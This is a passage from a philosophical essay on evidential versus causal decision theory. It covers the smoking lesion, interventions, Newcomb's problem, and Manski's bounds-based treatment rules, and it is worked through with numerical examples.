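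She can reason this way because the story stipulates that smoking is harmless. In most real decisions, an agent wants to know whether the act has an effect and how large it is. The doctor in the HAART debate could not have decided by noting that her reasons for prescribing the drug differed from her colleagues'. She would have learned that the crude death rates did not apply to her patient, but she would still have needed rates that did.

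There is also a limit to how similar the members of the class can be. Suppose they all have the same evidence, preferences and rule of choice as the smoker. If that rule selects a single act, they all do the same thing. If they all smoke, the share of non-smokers with the lesion is undefined, because the class contains no non-smokers. The simplest rule needs a frequency for each act, so it cannot be applied to this class. The smoker has to include people who chose differently, and then judge that whatever made them choose differently is unrelated to the lesion.

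### Causal knowledge in the choice of class

This judgement seems to be about causes. To test this, we can keep the numbers in the table and change the labels, as Lindley and Novick did. We replace the third feature, a desire, with inflamed airways, so that smoking causes inflammation and inflammation causes the lesion. Of the 4,200 smokers, 86% have inflamed airways, compared with 7% of the non-smokers, and half of all people with inflamed airways have the lesion.

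Someone who compares smokers and non-smokers within each row again finds no difference. But she would be seriously mistaken to conclude that smoking is safe, because it raises her risk of the lesion from 8.1% to 43.6%. The desire and the inflammation screen off the lesion from smoking equally well, so the frequencies do not show which one to hold fixed.

A defender of the tickle defence can say the difference is that, when the agent chooses, she already knows whether she feels the desire but can't yet know whether smoking will inflame her airways. This is Christensen's point about the height of unsown plants, and it is a good reason not to hold the inflammation fixed. But it doesn't show that holding the desire fixed is enough. The lesion might also make people smoke in some way that doesn't involve the desire, and the agent has to rule this out before she can apply the 50% rate to both of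 her acts.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a test for correlations of this kind. The agent picks a feature that matters to her and is correlated with her act, but which she knows her act cannot influence, such as a lesion correlated with smoking. She supposes first that the feature is present, then that it is absent. If she has the lesion, her low probability of having it given that she abstains is misleading. If she does not have it, her high probability of having it given that she smokes is misleading. She compares the two probabilities in order to choose, so she is certain to use a misleading one. By contrast, a patient who treats a sore throat as a sign of a cold uses only the evidence she actually gets, which is only occasionally misleading.

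When a case fails the test, the paper recommends replacing the two conditional probabilities with equal "fictive" ones. If the smoker uses the population rate of 23% for both, smoking scores 1 − 2.3 = −1.3 and abstaining scores −2.3, so she smokes. This has the same effect as adjustment and also works for a smoker who is unsure of her motives. However, the agent can use the test only if she knows her act does not influence the feature, and the paper accepts that this requirement brings in part of causal decision theory.

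The paper argues from a case invented by the philosopher Andy Egan that agents should not ignore everything their acts would reveal about them. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, which would rise to 90% if he pressed. Getting rid of the psychopaths is worth 10 to him and his own death is worth −100. Causal decision theory uses the 1% figure, so pressing scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 and he presses. With the 90% figure, pressing scores −89 and he leaves the button alone. The paper reports strong support for leaving it alone in informal polls of philosophers who had not studied decision theory.

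Paul is deliberating, just like the smoker. If deliberating were enough to make an agent unrepresentative of the people who perform an act, Paul could dismiss the thought that only psychopaths press the button, and few people would advise him to do that. So a defender of the selection-bias argument can't rely only on the fact that the agent is deliberating, and has to explain why the smoker's reasons make her different from other smokers while Paul's reasons don't make him different from other people who press the button.

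### When the lesion affects deliberation

The tickle defence has more trouble if the lesion influences how people think as well as what they want. Suppose that it also makes them less likely to resist a desire. Among the 4,000 people who feel the desire, 98% of those with the lesion smoke, compared with 82% of those without it. In total, 90% of them still smoke, but the lesion rates are no longer equal:

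Smokers with the desire: 1,960 of 3,600, or 54%

Non-smokers with the desire: 40 of 400, or 10%

An agent who knows that she has the desire and uses these rates will abstain, since smoking would score about −4.4 and abstaining −1. The narrower class has not helped her, because the gap in lesion rates within it is 44 points, slightly more than the 42 points in the whole population.

Eells's extension was meant for such cases. Suppose the lesion's influence on a person's thinking shows up in the way she leans after considering the question once, and that people then nearly always act as they lean. An agent who finds herself leaning towards smoking can put her probability of having the lesion at about 54%, and one who leans the other way can put hers at about 10%, whatever she does next. In either case smoking adds 1 to her score, so she smokes.

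This assumes that the lesion does nothing after that point. If it also affects who changes her mind at the last moment, the final choice gives further evidence about whether the agent has the lesion, and she would have to notice this influence too. Brian Skyrms argued that even if one grants Eells's assumptions about deliberation, the evidential theory does not reliably agree with the causal one. In practice, hardly anyone in the records leaned one way and acted the other, so the claim that the lesion rate would be the same for such people depends on an assumption about how the lesion works.

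One suggestion in the discussion of the online post is that the question becomes ill defined if the lesion affects the ability to reason. Some strategies may then be impossible for the agent, or she may be able to carry them out only with some probability. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the best-known form of evidential decision theory in the 1960s, took a similar view. In *Decision*, he works through the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that one version of a gene might lead people both to smoke and to get cancer.

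Jeffrey's smoker thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad version. People with the bad version continue to smoke 90% of the time, and 20% of them get cancer. For the good version, the figures are 50% and 1%. The probability of cancer is then

If she continues: (0.3 × 0.9 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.5 × 1%) / 0.62 = 9.3%

If she quits: (0.3 × 0.1 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.5 × 1%) / 0.38 = 2.5%

With the utilities Jeffrey gives her, quitting is better by 1.8. But continuing would be better by 4.2 if she learned that she had the bad version, and by 4.96 if she learned that she had the good version.

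Jeffrey doubts that the smoker has a decision to make, although she would prefer to continue smoking whatever she learned about her genes, which looks like an argument for continuing. If she believes the hypothesis, she must think that her genes have already committed her to one of two gambles, one with nine-to-one odds that she continues and the other with even odds. She is trying to discover how her mind is already made up. Continuing and quitting are news to her, and he thinks it reasonable for her to prefer the news that she quits.

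He also offers a more formal reason to reject such problems. An agent who takes all the lesion and smoking rates as her own probabilities has thereby fixed how likely she is to smoke. For the original smoking lesion table, the odds are

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = [P(smoke | lesion) × P(lesion | abstain)] / [P(abstain | lesion) × P(lesion | smoke)]

= (79.6% × 8.1%) / (20.4% × 43.6%) = 0.72

She must therefore be 42% confident that she will smoke. But this figure must move towards 0% or 100% as she decides, so at least one of the other figures must change too. If she decides to abstain and keeps the 8.1%, her probability of having the lesion drops from 23% to 8.1%, as if deciding had improved her health. If she keeps the 23% instead, she learns nothing about the lesion from her decision.

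Jeffrey uses the stability of conditional probabilities to describe causal judgements without presupposing causes. If someone thinks that smoking causes cancer, her probability of cancer given that she smokes will stay the same as she becomes more confident that she will smoke. In Fisher's case, however, the 9.3% rises towards 20% as she becomes surer that she has the bad version and falls towards 1% as she becomes surer that she has the good one. Jeffrey thinks that evidential decision theory works well for genuine decisions, where these conditional probabilities are stable.

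His diagnosis is illuminating, but it leaves the smoker without advice. Advice would be pointless if the gene left her no influence over whether she continued, but if she has some influence, she can still ask how to use it. An agent who starts from frequencies also cannot tell from the table which of her probabilities should stay fixed while she deliberates.

### If everyone followed the rule

The participant who proposed the selection-bias argument also asked where the correlation between smoking and the lesion could come from. If everyone followed the simplest rule and nobody knew whether they had the lesion, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that supports the rule's advice to abstain could not exist. So the smokers in the records either did not follow the rule or knew more than the agent does, and she should not compare herself with them.

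The first conclusion does not follow. Existing smokers may use a different rule from the agent, but the lesion could still influence people who use hers. Suppose that everyone resolves to abstain, but 10% of people with the lesion and 1% of the others smoke anyway. If 23% of the population has the lesion, 75% of the remaining smokers would have it, compared with 21% of the non-smokers, which is a stronger correlation than before.

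The second conclusion is more persuasive if the lesion has no such influence. Suppose everyone abstains except a few people who smoke because a coin lands heads. The lesion rate is 23% in both groups, so anyone who consults the new figures will smoke. If everyone then smokes except a few people who abstain because of a coin toss, the lesion rate is again the same in both groups, and the advice does not change. Smoking is therefore the only recommendation that the figures still support once everyone follows it. The same is true of wearing sunscreen in the beach example.

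That is a good reason for a health authority to recommend smoking in the imaginary case, but it does not show that a single agent with only today's records is using them wrongly. Her choice will not change how other people behave, and she has no figures from the world in which everyone follows the rule. To imagine those figures, she would already need a view about what the lesion does.

### Price on causal belief

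Price thinks that such views enter an agent's probabilities at the start. *Egan and Agents* reports that he questions whether Coco would have the conditional probabilities that cause trouble for the evidential theory. The usual version of the case assumes that Coco should think a migraine less likely if he gives up chocolate. But if he is convinced that giving it up would make no difference, perhaps he should not think so.

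Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, develops this into an account of causal belief modelled on Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought that something deserved to be called chance only if knowledge of it could constrain a rational person's confidence. Price likewise treats it as part of what causation is that beliefs about it constrain the conditional probabilities an agent uses in evidential decision theory. If she thinks that smoking does not influence the lesion, she should assign the same probability to having the lesion whether she supposes that she smokes or that she abstains.

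Price extends this to strange cases using an idea from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed and a reliable crystal ball shows heads. Lewis allowed the agent to be confident of heads even though the chance was still one half. On Hall's approach, as Price describes it, the crystal ball makes the chance itself unusual, so the agent's confidence always matches the chance. Price likewise holds that if an agent who has considered everything still has good reason to treat her act as evidence for an outcome, then the causal relation is unusual. He therefore agrees with causal theorists about realistic cases and with one-boxers about the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem.

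Price himself raises the objection that this is "little more than a verbal trick". If it is irrational for some smokers to abstain, calling the link between smoking and the lesion causal does not make it rational. The objection is strongest when the lesion affects deliberation. Suppose an agent still has probabilities of 54% and 10% after thinking everything through. On Price's view, she treats smoking as a cause of the lesion. A causal theorist can reply that a scan at birth would have shown whether she had the lesion, and that nothing she does now could change its result.

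The proposal is more than a change of name, though, because it explains why an agent should care about causes. If her causal beliefs did not affect what she expected to follow from her acts, it would be unclear why she should choose by them. The proposal also fits how people ordinarily reason. Someone who learns that chocolate does not cause migraines stops expecting to avoid them by giving up chocolate. She does not calculate with one set of probabilities and then correct them with another.

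However, this explanation is of little use to an agent who starts from population frequencies until she has the causal belief. If the table includes the desire, Price's view requires her probability of having the lesion to be the same for both acts. If it includes the inflammation instead, the view allows her to use 43.6% and 8.1%.

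## When a choice counts as an intervention

Price builds an agent's causal beliefs into her conditional probabilities. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), had earlier put them into the description of what she does. They argue that evidential and causal theorists can both choose by conditional expected value, and that much of their dispute is about what to condition on. It could be the event that the act occurs, or it could be an action that brings this event about. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, writes the shared rule as

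value of deciding on x = Σ over y of P(y | decide(x)) × V(decide(x), y)

Here y ranges over the possible states of the world, and V measures how good it is to decide on x in state y. If "decide(x)" means only that the agent does x, the rule is evidential decision theory. If it means that she intervenes to do x, the rule usually yields the same choice as causal decision theory. "Intervention" here means a cause that fixes the act and that no other factor under consideration influences.

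### How an intervention cuts the link

The smoking lesion case has three variables:

cancer ← lesion → smoking

Suppose that 50% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 10% of the others. With the earlier lesion rates, 27.4% of smokers and 13.2% of non-smokers then get cancer. The probability of any combination of the three variables is a product with one factor for each:

P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

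The middle factor represents the arrow from the lesion to smoking. Now add an intervention:

cancer ← lesion → smoking ← intervention

If the agent intervenes to smoke, she smokes whether or not she has the lesion. The middle factor drops out, which leaves P(lesion) × P(cancer | lesion). Her risk of cancer is 23% × 50% + 77% × 10% = 19.2%, the same as if she intervenes to abstain.

The intervention removes only the arrows that lead into the act. If smoking also caused cancer, the last factor would be P(cancer | lesion, smoking) and would stay in the calculation. The calculation would then be the same as adjusting for the lesion.

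The intervention is independent of the lesion by the Markov condition, because the only path between them runs through smoking, a collider, and the agent does not yet know whether she will smoke. The intervention variable works much like Dawid's regime indicator, except that it has its own probability.

The method also works for a correlation that exists only within the agent's own reference class. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern imagines a planet where two genes each make people short. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy is short, dislikes smoking and does not know which genes he has. Suppose that 10% of people carry each gene, independently, and that only carriers are short. Carriers of the smoking gene smoke 80% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. Across the planet, smokers and non-smokers carry the cancer gene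 equally often, but among short people, 27% of smokers carry it, compared with 80% of non-smokers, because a short person who lacks one gene must have the other. If Muggsy used the frequencies among short people, he would take up smoking to avoid cancer. But an intervention to smoke would give him no evidence about his genes, so he puts his probability of having the cancer gene at 53% whether or not he smokes, and he doesn't smoke.

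Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends the proposal to problems with crystal balls and time travellers. As Stern describes his view, people should use causal models to make explicit both their causal assumptions and the question they are asking. An insurer who knows only that a customer smokes needs the probability of cancer given smoking, which is 27.4%. A smoker who wonders what would happen if she made herself smoke needs a different probability, 19.2%. It helps to keep these questions separate, but the graph does not show that a deliberating smoker is making herself smoke in the technical sense.

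### Agents who may not be intervening

People's upbringing, tastes and genes influence what they choose, so an ordinary choice may not be an intervention. The difficulty is obvious in Newcomb's problem. The predictor usually forecasts people's choices correctly, but an intervention would be independent of the forecast. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that one can fill in the details of the problem so that the agent should think she cannot intervene, or should be unsure whether she can. He thinks she still has a genuine decision to make in either case.

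Suppose the smoker is unsure in this way. Let c be her probability that she is intervening, and assume that it is the same whichever act she considers. A natural way to extend the rule is to mix the two sets of figures:

P(lesion | smoke) = c × 23% + (1 − c) × 43.6%

P(lesion | abstain) = c × 23% + (1 − c) × 8.1%

With smoking worth 1 and the lesion −10, as before, the results are as follows.

| Confidence that she is intervening | Lesion if she smokes | Lesion if she abstains | Score for smoking | Score for abstaining |
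|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 23% | −1.30 | −2.30 |
| 80% | 27.1% | 20.0% | −1.71 | −2.00 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 15.6% | −2.33 | −1.56 |
| 0% | 43.6% | 8.1% | −3.36 | −0.81 |

She smokes if c is above about 72% and otherwise abstains. It is odd for her choice to depend on c, since smoking is harmless in every row. The assumption that c is the same for both acts may also be false. If people who intervene smoke more often than people who don't, choosing to smoke is evidence of intervening, and she needs a different c for each act.

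A causal theorist can reply that only interventions are genuine choices and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. Stern sets out this reply in his later paper. On this view, even an agent who is confident that she is not intervening should ignore that possibility and choose as if c were 100%. This gives the causal verdict, but it requires a demanding view of choice. A smoker who thinks her habits have some influence on her decision might reasonably want advice for the situation she believes she is in.

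### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that decision theory needs interventions. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, he points out that there may be none to condition on. Suppose the agent's character and circumstances fully determine her choice, and the predictor's occasional errors come only from imperfect evidence about them. Then nothing else influences the choice. The agent still has to choose, and Schwarz thinks a decision theory should not presuppose that her choice is undetermined.

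Even where outside influences on a choice exist, they may not be suitable for judging the agent's options. For example, random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles might occasionally make her take one box. These fluctuations would count as interventions because they are independent of the prediction, but she doesn't control them, so it would be strange to judge her options by what happens when they occur.

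Stern (2017) raises the remaining objection in *Interventionist decision theory*. A causal graph constrains objective chances, but an agent who is unsure of the chances can treat two things as evidence for each other without thinking that anything connects them. Stern illustrates this with two meteorologists. One gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai on the same day, and the other gives 40% for each. Both treat the two events as independent. An agent who is sure that one of them is right, but has no idea which, starts with a 60% probability of bad air. When she sees rain in New Orleans, she becomes two-thirds confident in the first meteorologist, and her probability of bad air in Shanghai rises to 67%.

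Schwarz applies the same reasoning to a choice. Suppose the smoker gives equal probability to two hypotheses. On one, an intervention to smoke and cancer each have a 90% chance. On the other, each has a 10% chance. They are independent on both hypotheses. Her probability of cancer is 50%, but if she supposes that she intervenes to smoke, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely and her probability of cancer becomes

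0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

She would abstain because of a correlation that she knows is not causal, even though she is certain that she is intervening.

Stern's remedy in 2017 was to calculate the value of each intervention separately under each causal hypothesis K, and then average using the agent's plain probabilities for the hypotheses:

Σ over K of Cr(K) × Σ over o of Cr(o | do(a), K) × u(o)

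The risk of cancer is then 50% for both acts. This is close to Skyrms's formula, with causal models serving as K. Schwarz concluded that interventions were no longer needed. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses could be that the opaque box is full or that it is empty, and taking both boxes is better under either hypothesis.

Schwarz soon reported, in *IDT again*, that Stern had convinced him the repair was not so easy. In a standard causal model, an arrow from the prediction to the contents of the box requires the contents to depend on the prediction. But if a hypothesis makes the box certain to be full, its contents don't seem to depend on the prediction. If the agent instead uses a single model in which the predictor is usually right, her choice remains correlated with the contents. This left Schwarz more doubtful that causal models could provide a decision theory that ignores all such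 correlations.

In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), Stern explains how further assumptions about choice might rescue the 1994 proposal. One assumption, which he calls chance transparency, is that someone making a genuine choice must be certain of the chance that she will choose each option. In Schwarz's example, the two hypotheses gave different chances of an intervention to smoke, so intervening was evidence for one of them. If both gave the same chance, the smoker's probability of cancer would stay at 50%.

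Chance transparency does not help an agent who has news from the future. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking could cause this, and so could a genetic condition that is much more dangerous to the baby. Given the oracle's news, even an intervention to smoke lowers the probability of the condition, although it cannot change the baby's genes. For such cases, Stern considers chance indifference, the stronger idea that all the options in a genuine choice must have equal chances. He uses it to justify the view that the woman should update on an intervention that brings about a low birth weight, not on the low birth weight itself, which leaves her no reason to smoke.

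This standard seems too strict, because it implies that a smoker who has a 90% chance of lighting up is not making a genuine choice. Stern leaves the matter open and accepts that someone who rejects these assumptions could use his paper as an argument against the causal theory.

### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

Suppose Newcomb's predictor has been right 99% of the time, both about people who took one box and about people who took two. The payoffs are as follows.

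| | She forecast one box | She forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the black box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The conditional frequencies favour taking one box:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These frequencies could come from a crude method. Suppose the predictor predicts that everyone over 40 will take one box and everyone younger will take both. Of 1,000 older players, 990 take one box, and of 1,000 younger players, 990 take both. Then 990 of the 1,000 people who took one box found a million, and so did ten of the 1,000 who took both. A 30-year-old who knows the method knows that her black box is empty, so she should take both boxes under either theory. If she followed the simplest rule, she would take only that box and get nothing.

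Suppose instead that the predictor has studied everyone closely enough to be right 99% of the time in every group the agent can identify, including people who have noticed their own leanings and thought the problem through. The tickle defence no longer helps, because the agent knows nothing about herself that screens off the forecast from her choice. Thinking that she may be intervening also makes little difference. By the same kind of mixture as for the smoker, she would have to be about 99.9% sure of this before conditional expected value favoured taking both boxes.

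In Newcomb's problem, the argument for taking only one box is that the chooser should expect to end up $979,000 richer than if she takes both. Stern, who sympathises with the causal theory, calls it a truism that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off. He thinks causal theorists should give a better explanation for departing from this truism than the complaint that the problem rewards irrationality.

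Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, argued against taking both boxes by considering the fair price of a friend's winnings. Suppose an investor can buy whatever the friend has won, knowing which choice she made but not what was in the black box. A fair price is $990,000 if she took one box and $11,000 if she took both. A causal theorist would pay these prices too. The friend should accept $20,000 for her winnings if she took both boxes, but refuse it if she took one. It seems perverse for her to choose the option whose winnings she would value so much less.

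The argument shows that the two sides can agree about what to expect after learning of a choice. But a causal theorist can accept all these prices and still take both boxes. An annuity that pays until someone dies is worth less if that person has just entered intensive care, but this is no reason to refuse intensive care. The prices also depend on what the investor knows. An investor who had looked inside the black box would pay exactly $1,000 more for the winnings if the friend took both boxes, whether the black box was full or empty, so she would always hope that the friend took both.

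Isaacs and Levinstein state the disagreement in a way that isolates a single term. Let K be a full description of the factors the agent's act cannot influence, and U(a, K) the expected utility of act a given K. The values of a are then

Evidential: Σ over K of P(K | a) × U(a, K)

Causal: Σ over K of P(K) × U(a, K)

If the agent's probability that the black box is full is q, the causal value of taking one box is $1,000,000 × q, and the causal value of taking both is $1,000 more, whatever q is. Isaacs and Levinstein think each choice of weights can seem natural. When she wants to know how well she will do if she performs an act, it makes sense to consider only the worlds where she performs it. But it also seems strange to count something in an act's favour when the act does nothing to bring it about.

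Some views side with different camps on different problems. In *Objective chance, indicative conditionals and decision theory*, Vinci (1988) proposes that agents use the objective chances they believe in, and fix the values of these chances by indicative conditionals that link acts to outcomes ("if I do this, that will happen"). He agrees with the causal theory about common causes such as the smoking lesion, but takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss functional decision theory, which has the same form as the causal formula but treats the agent as controlling the output of her decision procedure. If the predictor worked out what that procedure would recommend, the agent also controls the forecast, so she takes one box.

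### A causal case for one box

Some philosophers accept the causal theory and still think it favours one box. Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1976. The usual explanation for why two-boxers end up poor is that the game rewards irrationality, but he came to find this self-pitying and wrong. His argument in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* starts with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. One evening a scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check her intention, and the money does not depend on whether she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so she seemingly cannot sincerely intend to.

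Spohn adds the decision to the causal graph as a variable separate from the act:

scanner reading ← decision → drinking

If she decides before midnight and firmly refuses to reconsider, her decision causes both the reading and the drinking. The money is worth more to her than a few hours of illness, so the causal theory favours deciding to drink. The next day she carries out the decision. Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same structure:

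prediction ← decision → taking one box

The decision to take one box now causes the million. He contrasts this with the usual reading, in which some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and taking both boxes is right. His versions of the smoking case differ in the same way. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire causes cancer other than through smoking, she should try not to have the desire, and so not smoke.

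The argument is convincing for the toxin, because the scientist makes her offer in advance. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears of the offer when the boxes are already full or empty. Spohn responds that she may have been committed to one box all along and merely discovers this by deliberating, just as people can believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. If she can still abandon the commitment in front of the boxes, doing so gains her $1,000 and cannot change the prediction. If she can't, she is much like Jeffrey's smoker, finding out how her mind is already made up.

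### An evidential case for two

Knab (2018), in *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology*, argues that evidential theorists should take both boxes. He starts with people who try to exploit a correlation. In his example, a gene makes its carriers drink heavily and also gives them a high IQ. A man who dislikes alcohol reads about the correlation and forces himself to drink. His drinking is no evidence that he has the gene, because carriers would drink even without knowing about the correlation and he would not. This resembles the argument about people who throw away good coats, but Knab is more precise about what makes exploiters different. They should ask what they would have done without knowing about the correlation.

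In Knab's version of Newcomb's problem, a cash machine in the desert offers $1,000 to each of 1,000 people. Everyone who refuses then discovers that $1,000,000 had been deposited in her bank account moments earlier. An agent who has watched all this steps up to the machine. The people who refused didn't know that refusing was correlated with a deposit, and without that knowledge the agent would have taken the $1,000. Knab infers that she lacks whatever made them refuse, so refusing now would not be evidence of a deposit.

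Suppose a second group of people had watched the first, so that they, unlike the first group, knew about the correlation, and those who refused the $1,000 again got the million. Knab answers that a consistent evidential theorist would have taken the $1,000 in the second group too, so she also lacks whatever made people in that group refuse. The same reasoning applies to any later group.

This is persuasive for medical correlations, since a gene that makes people drink had its effect before anyone knew of the correlation, but less so for a predictor whom everyone already believes to be reliable. Knab responds to this objection with a dilemma. If the predictor's accuracy depends on people's belief in it, the case becomes oddly self-referential, because the agent can make her accurate by believing that she is. If her accuracy does not depend on that belief, he thinks anyone with the feature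 that makes people refuse would refuse without the belief too.

The second half of the dilemma seems mistaken. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that 1,000 people who doubt her powers will all take the money. She is also right about 99% of another 1,000 people who believe in her powers, half of whom refuse. People's belief in her powers affects whether they refuse, but not her accuracy. An agent therefore can't tell from what she would have done as a doubter whether she is a believer who takes the money or one who refuses, and she is still left with the 99% rate among believers.

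### What depends on the situation

Spohn and Knab both change the usual verdict by changing what the agent believes about her situation. Spohn has her believe that her decision causes the forecast, while Knab has her believe that her choice is not evidence of it. Either belief could be true of someone who faces a predictor that has been right 99% of the time.

| Situation | Probability of the million given one box | Given two boxes | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
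|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor goes by age and the agent is 30 | 0% | 0% | Two | Two |
| The agent knows that her choice is an intervention | q | q | Two | Two |
| The agent's decision comes before the forecast and causes it | 99% | 1% | One | One |
| The forecast comes first and is 99% accurate for deliberating agents like her | 99% | 1% | One | Two |

It matters whether the million depends causally on anything the agent can still decide, and whether her choice is still evidence about factors she cannot influence (K) once she has taken account of everything she knows. If her choice is not evidence about K, P(K | a) equals P(K) for every act, and the evidential and causal formulas give the same values, as in the first two rows. In the third row, the forecast is no longer part of K, because her decision influences it.

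The choice depends on the theory only in the last row. The evidential theorist uses P(K | a) as the weight, and the causal theorist uses P(K). They could agree about every frequency, causal arrow and probability and still choose differently. With these prizes, an evidential theorist takes one box if the predictor's accuracy for people like her exceeds 50.05%, so the disagreement doesn't require a correlation anywhere near 99%.

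### Paying for better news

Since no further fact about the predictor would settle the last row, philosophers have looked for cases in which following one of the two formulas would be plainly foolish. Isaacs and Levinstein offer such a case against the evidential theory. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and keep the result secret. If it lands heads, they will release John unharmed, and if tails, they will torture him. Before either happens, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise it flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

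Suppose a coin is tossed in each of 2,000 runs, landing heads in half and tails in half. John sees a red light. Paying cannot affect the coin, but his probability of torture is 90% if he is someone who doesn't pay and 86.7% if he is someone who does.

| | Red flashes in runs that end in torture | Red flashes in runs that end in release | Share in runs that end in torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
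| John always pays | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

Paying adds 90 red flashes to each kind of run. The extra flashes come from runs in which the first light was red and the second would have been green without the payment. That sequence has a 9% chance after either heads or tails.

The added flashes make each flash weaker evidence of torture, but half of the runs end in torture whatever John does. If he follows the evidential theory and cares enough about torture, he still pays for the added flashes. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-warning service to send false alarms so that each warning is less worrying.

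They also turn the popular argument for taking one box against the evidential theory. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to end up rich, whereas people who pay in John's cell are tortured just as often as people who don't, and have less money. John can't use the tickle defence, because the evidence comes from his actual choice, not from an earlier inclination. He could avoid this result by treating his present choice as an intervention, since it would then be no evidence of what he did in an earlier round. But that would mean giving up the weights that make the evidential theory distinctive.

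As an evidential theorist can point out, 86.7% is the right degree of confidence for someone who pays and has just seen red. But the figure is a share of flashes, and John wants to avoid torture, not to improve that share. The case seems a stronger objection than Newcomb's problem, where both sides can point to something the agent gains.

Agents who follow the causal theory can also lose money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which such an agent loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book, a series of choices that together guarantee a loss.

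## Acting when the effect is known only within limits

The evidential and causal formulas both require a probability for each outcome of each act. A doctor who has only the records of Lindley and Novick's 80 patients may be unable to justify these probabilities. She doesn't know how her colleagues chose whom to treat, so she can't defend either the overall recovery rates of 50% and 40% or the rates adjusted for sex. The economist Charles Manski has worked since the late 1980s on what someone in her position can still conclude. Economists call her situation partial identification because the data and the assumptions she finds credible narrow the effect only to a range of values.

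### Bounds without assumptions

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts from the outcomes that nobody could observe. To learn how many patients would recover if everyone had the treatment, the doctor needs to know how the 40 untreated patients would have fared with it. In the worst case none of them would have recovered, and in the best case all of them would. Hence

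P(treated and recovered) ≤ recovery rate if everyone has the treatment ≤ P(treated and recovered) + P(untreated)

Of the 80 patients, 20 had the treatment and recovered, so the recovery rate if everyone had the treatment is between 25% and 25% + 50% = 75%, where the 50% is the share of patients who were not treated. Another 16 recovered without it, so the rate if nobody had the treatment is between 20% and 70%. The effect is the difference between the two rates, so it is between 25 − 70 = −45 and 75 − 20 = 55 percentage points. More records of the same kind would not narrow these limits.

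Whatever the counts, zero is inside the range or at one end of it, because each patient might have had the same outcome with or without the treatment. The treatment does the most harm if the 20 patients who failed to recover with it would have recovered without it, and the 16 who recovered without it would have failed to recover with it. These are 36 of the 80 patients, so the lowest possible effect is −45 points. The treatment does the most good if the 20 who recovered with it would have failed to recover without it, and the 24 who failed to recover without it would have recovered with it. These are the other 44 patients, so the highest possible effect is +55 points. The two groups always include every patient, so the range is always 100 points wide. Without the records, the doctor could say only that the effect was between −100 and +100 points. The records halve that range, but they can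 never establish by themselves that the treatment helps or that it harms.

Recording the patients' sex does not change the overall range unless the doctor also assumes something about sex. The range is −47.5 to 52.5 points for men and −42.5 to 57.5 for women, which average to the same −45 to 55 as before. This overall range contains both the ten-point gain in the overall rates and the ten-point loss after adjustment for sex.

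### Three rules on the same figures

Suppose the treatment is free and has no side effects, so only recovery matters. Under the maximin rule, the doctor chooses the option with the best worst case. At least 25% of patients recover if everyone is treated and at least 20% if no one is, so she treats everyone.

She could instead put a uniform prior on the range, so that every effect from −45 to +55 points is equally likely. The average effect is then a gain of five points, so she again treats everyone.

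Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. The doctor could fall 45 points short by treating everyone, or 55 points short by treating no one. A health planner who may split the population can do better than either. If she treats a share s of the patients, she loses (1 − s) × 55 points when the effect is +55 and s × 45 points when it is −45. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at s = 55%, where both are 24.75 points.

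| Option | Worst recovery rate | Average gain over treating no one, with an even prior | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 25% | 5 points | 45 points |
| Treat 55% | 22.75% | 2.75 points | 24.75 points |
| Treat no one | 20% | 0 | 55 points |

More generally, if the recovery rate is between L₁ and U₁ with treatment and between L₀ and U₀ without it, and either option could be the better one, the share to treat is

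(U₁ − L₀) / [(U₁ − L₀) + (U₀ − L₁)]

Manski (2009) shows in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* that, in a large class of planning problems, minimizing maximum regret means splitting the population between treatments. A planner who treats everyone may give them all the worse option. If she splits the population, some people certainly get the worse option, but she limits how many.

### Objections to the rules

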